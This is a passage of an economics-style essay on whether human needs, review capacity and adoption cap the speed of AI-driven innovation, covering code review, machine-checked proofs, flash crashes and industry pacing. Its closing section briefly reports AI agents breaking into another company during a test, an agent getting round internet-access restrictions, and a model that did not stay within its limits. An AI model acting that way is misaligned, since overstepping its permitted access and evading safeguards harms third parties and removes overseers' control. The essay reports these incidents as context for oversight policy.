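He drew on the work of two psychiatrists, Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who had scored disruptive life events from 11 points for a minor offence to 100 for the death of a spouse. They expected people with higher scores to fall ill more often. When Rahe and his colleagues followed about 2,500 American sailors for six months, they found a correlation of only 0.118 between score and illness, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variation. Hardly any of the listed events involve new technology, so even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown how much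 innovation people can take.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has a more elaborate theory, called social acceleration. Faster transport, communication and production should leave people with more free time, but people also come to expect to fit more into each hour. The seasons and daylight organised a medieval peasant's work, and he had few other things he could have been doing. Modern people could always be doing something else, so they feel they are falling behind. Rosa adds that the present contracts, meaning that people can rely on what they know about their circumstances for less and less time.

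Rosa argues that companies, governments and individuals have to keep speeding up merely to stay where they are. It is doubtful that this strain would stop acceleration. According to a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Technology, Speed, and Power*, people who are short of time call for faster technology to help them keep up. If so, the strain would increase the demand for innovation.

To find a ceiling, researchers would have to show that people take up fewer new things when more arrive. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from a food shop in California, where Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out either 6 or 24 kinds of jam for customers to taste. They reported in 2000 that 30% of the customers who stopped at the small display later bought some, compared with 3% at the large one. But in a 2010 analysis of 50 experiments on too much choice, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues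 found an average effect close to zero. Large selections put people off in some experiments and attracted them in others.

There is also little historical evidence that fixed human needs limit innovation. In *Engineered by slow time, living in (too) fast time*, manlius argues that technology now changes faster than minds and institutions can adapt, and gives three earlier examples. Industrial cities grew before they had sewers and decent housing. Countries built economies on coal and oil long before they tried to control the effect on the climate. Social media spread false stories faster than anyone could correct them. The essay's point is that all three caused damage, but people's failure to adapt did not stop the technology from spreading in any of these cases. manlius describes a widening gap but gives no rate of change beyond which people would refuse to go on.

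A reader of the essay replied that the problem is filtering rather than speed, and that people could live with much faster change if they had better ways to decide what deserved their attention. Brains already discard most of what the senses take in, and democracies don't require every citizen to master trade policy and epidemiology. The argument seems right for using technology, since most people take medicines they couldn't explain. It's less convincing for controlling technology, because whoever designs the filter has to understand what it lets through.

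Human understanding has a measurable limit. Someone who read 240 words a minute for every waking hour of the year would read about 84 million words. A single copy of a language model writing 75 words a second would produce as many in 13 days. No individual can keep up with even one such machine, although thousands of people dividing the reading could keep up with many. This limit is a reason to expect people to fall behind in comprehension, but not to expect the machines to slow down.

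### Demand and ability

The objection concerns only what people want, can use or can bear. One of Carr's readers wrote that Carr had dealt with the demand for innovation but not the supply. Concorde carried passengers from London to New York in about three and a half hours until 2003, when it stopped because too few people would pay enough to cover its costs. Engineers could have kept building supersonic airliners, and would have got better at it.

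The supply of innovation depends on how hard ideas are to find and who is looking for them. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* describes two opposing trends. Research is getting harder for people, but machines might come to do everything that human inventors do. Neither trend has much to do with whether human needs are fixed.

Demand affects the ability to innovate over time, because sales pay for research. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn showed in 2004 that when an ageing population enlarged the market for a type of drug, companies brought out more new drugs of that type. If people stopped wanting new things, research budgets would shrink and there would be fewer inventions.

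Cheap machine thinking would weaken this link. A company that spends a billion dollars developing a product needs a very large market to recover the money. If machines cut the cost to a million dollars, a market a thousand times smaller would be enough, and companies could profitably serve many wants they now ignore. The saving would be much smaller for drugs, because thinking is only part of their development cost.

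Smart argued that fixed human needs limit only the innovation that humans initiate. He does not explain who or what would give machines a reason to keep innovating once people have what they want and stop asking for more.

The definition of technology-initiated innovation doesn't require machines to choose the problems, which can make this gap in Smart's explanation easy to miss. As long as people choose the problems, human wants limit technology-initiated innovation just as they limit human-initiated innovation. The explanation therefore works only if machines choose their own problems or people have reasons to innovate that don't depend on consumers' needs.

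### What else could drive innovation

Competition between companies is the best documented of these reasons. Van Lente describes how developing a promising technology becomes compulsory. Engineers and managers share an expectation about the next step, each company plans for it for fear that a rival will get there first, and the promise becomes a target they use to measure their progress. Chip makers kept planning the next doubling of circuits on a chip because they expected their competitors to reach it, and they didn't have to wait for customers to say how they would use the extra circuits.

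Competition can push innovation well ahead of demand, but companies eventually have to sell something because their investors expect revenue. If consumers had stopped wanting anything new, rival companies would run out of money, though they might produce many inventions first.

States don't depend on consumers in this way, because they can pay for weapons out of taxes. The New World Encyclopedia lists cannon, muskets, guided missiles and nuclear bombs among the innovations that gave the countries that had them dominance over others. A government wants to be stronger than its rivals, so each side's improvement increases the other's demand, and neither ever has enough. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Arms-control treaties show that rivals can sometimes agree to stop, but each side has to trust that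 the other has stopped too.

Scientific aims also lie outside ordinary consumer demand. European governments, for example, paid for most of the collider that found the Higgs boson. Scientists seem unlikely to run out of questions, but they have to persuade taxpayers or donors to pay for the equipment. Research of this kind therefore grows only as fast as other people's willingness to fund it, unless machines make it much cheaper.

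Machines with aims of their own would fill the gap in Smart's explanation most completely, but this is still a prediction. Smart (2025) argued that advanced, autonomous artificial intelligence will become trustworthy only by reproducing the intelligence, emotion, immunity and sociability that evolution gave living things. Such a machine might want things and invent to get them, and we couldn't use Maslow's list of human needs to predict when it would have enough.

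A machine without aims of its own can still choose smaller problems within the one it was given, such as replacing a salt in a battery. This can lead to a long series of inventions nobody requested, but the work ends when the inventor has her battery or stops paying for the electricity. A machine with its own aims would have no such stopping point, but it would still need chips and power. As long as people supplied these, it would have to offer something they wanted in return.

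## Where human checking and adoption set the pace

Even when people want an invention, someone has to check that it works, someone with authority has to approve it, and customers or companies have to adopt it. Suppose a machine sends ten proposals a day to reviewers who can handle eight. The backlog grows by two a day, so after 100 days there are 200 proposals waiting and a new one takes 25 days to reach a reviewer. If the machine had sent 20 a day, the wait would be 150 days, and the reviewers would still handle only eight a day. A queue like this limits how many projects finish, in addition to the limit Amdahl's law places on how soon any one project can finish.

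### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague reads before anyone merges them into the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

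The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose 2.3-fold. Other things changed over the same period, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with the output of coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

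Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

People were still reviewing more code than before because the total had grown so much. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number with no human review rose about ninefold.

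Human review slowed the work down. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from their first human review to merging. But the company doubled its output, because it let much of the extra code skip human review.

Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes afterwards, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reversals are a crude measure, though, and wouldn't reveal code that works today but nobody at the company understands. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than most companies could expect. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and estimates of the average gain after adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

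### From code to software that people use

Merged code still has to be released to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reached users, using data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

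| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, with zero meaning that it can't at all.

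A simple formula with this elasticity is

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code from machines, H is human effort, and both start at 1. The equal weights are only for illustration. Doubling X raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by 26%. The formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for research has an elasticity of 1, which sets no such ceiling. If research resembles software development, their formula is much too generous.

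Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole pattern, however. The largest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 3.9, comes before any reviewer sees the code, and part of it may occur because AI tools write longer code. Developers can also use extra commits to improve a release instead of making another one.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in all four, by very different amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may have needed more time to discover them; we can't tell which from the data. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable even if nobody downloads it.

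### The 722 manuscripts

A proof needs no factory, clinical trial or customers, so in mathematics most of the delay after the idea comes from checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

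If checking each manuscript took an expert two weeks, one person would need nearly 28 years to check the whole collection. A hundred experts could finish in under four months, but each would need to know the right field and be willing to put their own research aside.

Readers found mistakes almost at once. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

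By late November, mathematicians still did not know how much of the collection was right. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of it to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

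Some of the papers are hard to check because they are hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, said the release began a new era for mathematics.

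### What a machine-checked proof settles

OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean version. When Lean accepts a complete proof, people don't need to recheck the reasoning, but they still need to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about.

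The difference can be easy to miss. Lean's ordinary subtraction for whole numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formal statement that looks right but means something else. One of OpenAI's manuscripts states a theorem about two-dimensional shapes built from triangles, but the Lean version leaves out the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its own documentation (*LeanReviewBench*, 2026).

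Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. *LeanReviewBench* cites a project on Brownian motion, the random jiggling of small particles, whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A program picked out 14 of them for a person to compare with the intended mathematics.

But people make mistakes in this work too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another seven papers, the models found that the original theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

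A mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version can go unnoticed for weeks, as happened with the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Four weeks after the company published the result on 8 September, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean version didn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

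People took longer to check OpenAI's next big claim. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. A committee of five physicists released the Lean code first and held back the 1,147-page manuscript while they checked it, releasing it about a month after the announcement. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes the kind of existence proof OpenAI produced. A follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, calls the committee's assessments of the parts about other physical theories "highly incomplete". Lean can't settle whether a theorem answers the question physicists were asking.

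Still, machine checking has become much faster. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain that it was right. From 2003 to 2014, Hales led a project to produce a version that a computer could check. OpenAI's 17 hours would be more than 5,000 times faster, though the two proofs are very different and Hansen's findings complicate the comparison.

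### Businesses that take up AI

Adoption is slower than checking in much of the economy. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. When it started in September 2023, just under 4% said they had used AI to produce goods or services. The figure had reached about 10% by the autumn of 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, including tasks such as marketing and accounting, and the figure jumped to about 18%.

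Most of that jump came from the wording, so the two series can't be treated as one. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that rate, the share would take almost five more years to reach half of all businesses. But new technologies rarely spread steadily. The survey also counts a café whose owner drafts an advert with a chatbot the same as a bank that has reorganised its work around AI.

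Reorganising work around a new technology is often the slow part of adopting it. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the nineteenth century, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations. Their share took about twenty more years to reach half. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

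Individuals can adopt a product much faster when they don't have to reorganise anything. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022. Machines might help companies reorganise, but staff would still have to learn new jobs, and managers would have to decide what to change.

### Trading faster than people can react

Because people no longer check each decision in securities trading, programs can respond to a price change in microseconds, thousands of times faster than a person can press a button.

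On 6 May 2010, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts each minute equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

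The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in them for five seconds, and when it resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Some shares had meanwhile sold for a penny. The crash was over in about half an hour. US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash through fake orders.

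Much shorter disturbances are common. Neil Johnson and colleagues, in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), looked for occasions when a share price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within a second and a half. They found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Events shorter than about a second followed a different pattern from longer ones, which they took as a sign that people could no longer take part and programs were reacting only to each other. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise she is in trouble.

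Anton Golub and colleagues had offered a simpler explanation in 2012. They found that most of the brief crashes they studied began with a type of order that lets a trader buy or sell on one exchange without waiting for better prices on others. One large order of this kind can move a price a long way without any complicated interaction between programs. Under either explanation, the price moves and often recovers before anyone can intervene.

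Even 45 minutes may be too short for people to find out what has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in that time, and the firm lost more than $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing new code from the computers where it was working properly.

Exchanges and regulators have since relied on automatic pauses, some of which date back to the crash of 1987.

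| Pause | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump on the US exchange IEX | Every incoming order | 350 microseconds |
| Chicago futures exchange, as in May 2010 | Orders that threaten to set off a chain of price falls | 5 seconds |
| Single US share | Price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Whole US stock market | S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13% | 15 minutes |
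| Whole US stock market | S&P 500 falls by 20% | Rest of the day |

IEX's speed bump sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable so that the fastest traders can't exploit prices that are a fraction of a millisecond out of date. It isn't meant to give people time to think. Only the pauses of several minutes bring trading back to human-scale time, and these are rare. The market-wide pause took effect four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

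Competition didn't remove these pauses, because exchanges have to follow the rules, but it did make trading between them faster. Eric Budish and colleagues (2015) studied brief gaps between the price of a futures contract in Chicago and that of a matching fund in New York. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed mainly to beat each other to the same profits.

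### Whether machines can take over the checking

Some researchers expect human review to disappear much as human traders did. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that because AI produces text faster than people can read it, scientific publishing will eventually settle into AI writing and reviewing papers. The company that He and colleagues studied has already moved in this direction. Any competitor that waited for a person to read every change would release its software later, and would gain nothing from the delay if customers couldn't see a difference in quality.

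AI checkers can also find mistakes that people miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the checking system OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and the main conclusions still held after the corrections.

One argument for a lasting human role is that AI reviewers tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. When an AI reviewer raised a point that no person had, the point was correct 82% of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism far more often than two people did, and a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms.

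Extra reviewers help most when their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer misses a certain error one time in five, three independent reviewers would all miss it only one time in 125, but three with identical blind spots would still miss it one time in five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives an example from number theory, where twelve rounds of checks with three leading AI systems found no error in a draft. OSVerify, which uses a different method of automated checking, then found one with an older model and no human reviewer.

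Authors and reviewers at AAAI, a large AI conference, were similarly divided after it tried AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54% of survey respondents found the reviews useful, while 49% said the reviews missed points that a person would probably have caught.

So the limit looks temporary where a check has a clear right answer, such as whether code passes a test or a step in a proof is valid. It is likely to last longer where people have to decide whether they want the result, or who is responsible if it does harm. A regulator could let a machine read a drug application in an hour and still insist that an official make the decision. That official might approve whatever the machine recommended without much checking, as many of the code reviewers seemed to do when they approved changes without comment.

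### Setting the pace by choice

People could also deliberately keep a human pace, as exchanges do when they halt trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

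Outside evaluators could see what a company was doing, but they wouldn't necessarily slow it down. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and in that time a company can replace the model under review. Evaluators could set the pace only if the company had to wait for their findings.

OpenAI has voluntarily paused work more than once. In August it said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the company halted other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that in internal tests didn't reliably stay within its limits.

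Opponents think a general slowdown is unnecessary or would put the United States at a disadvantage. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A slowdown would also delay any benefits of AI, which is a serious drawback if the technology speeds up medicine even half as much as Amodei expects.

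Voluntary pauses are hardest to keep up when the race is close. A company can stop for two weeks and stay ahead if it leads its rivals by six months, but not if it leads by ten days. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

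A stock exchange avoids this problem because it can halt all trading at once, but no one has that power over AI development. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. A pause binding both countries would require each to know whether the other was still training new models, and auditors inside American companies can't provide that information to both.
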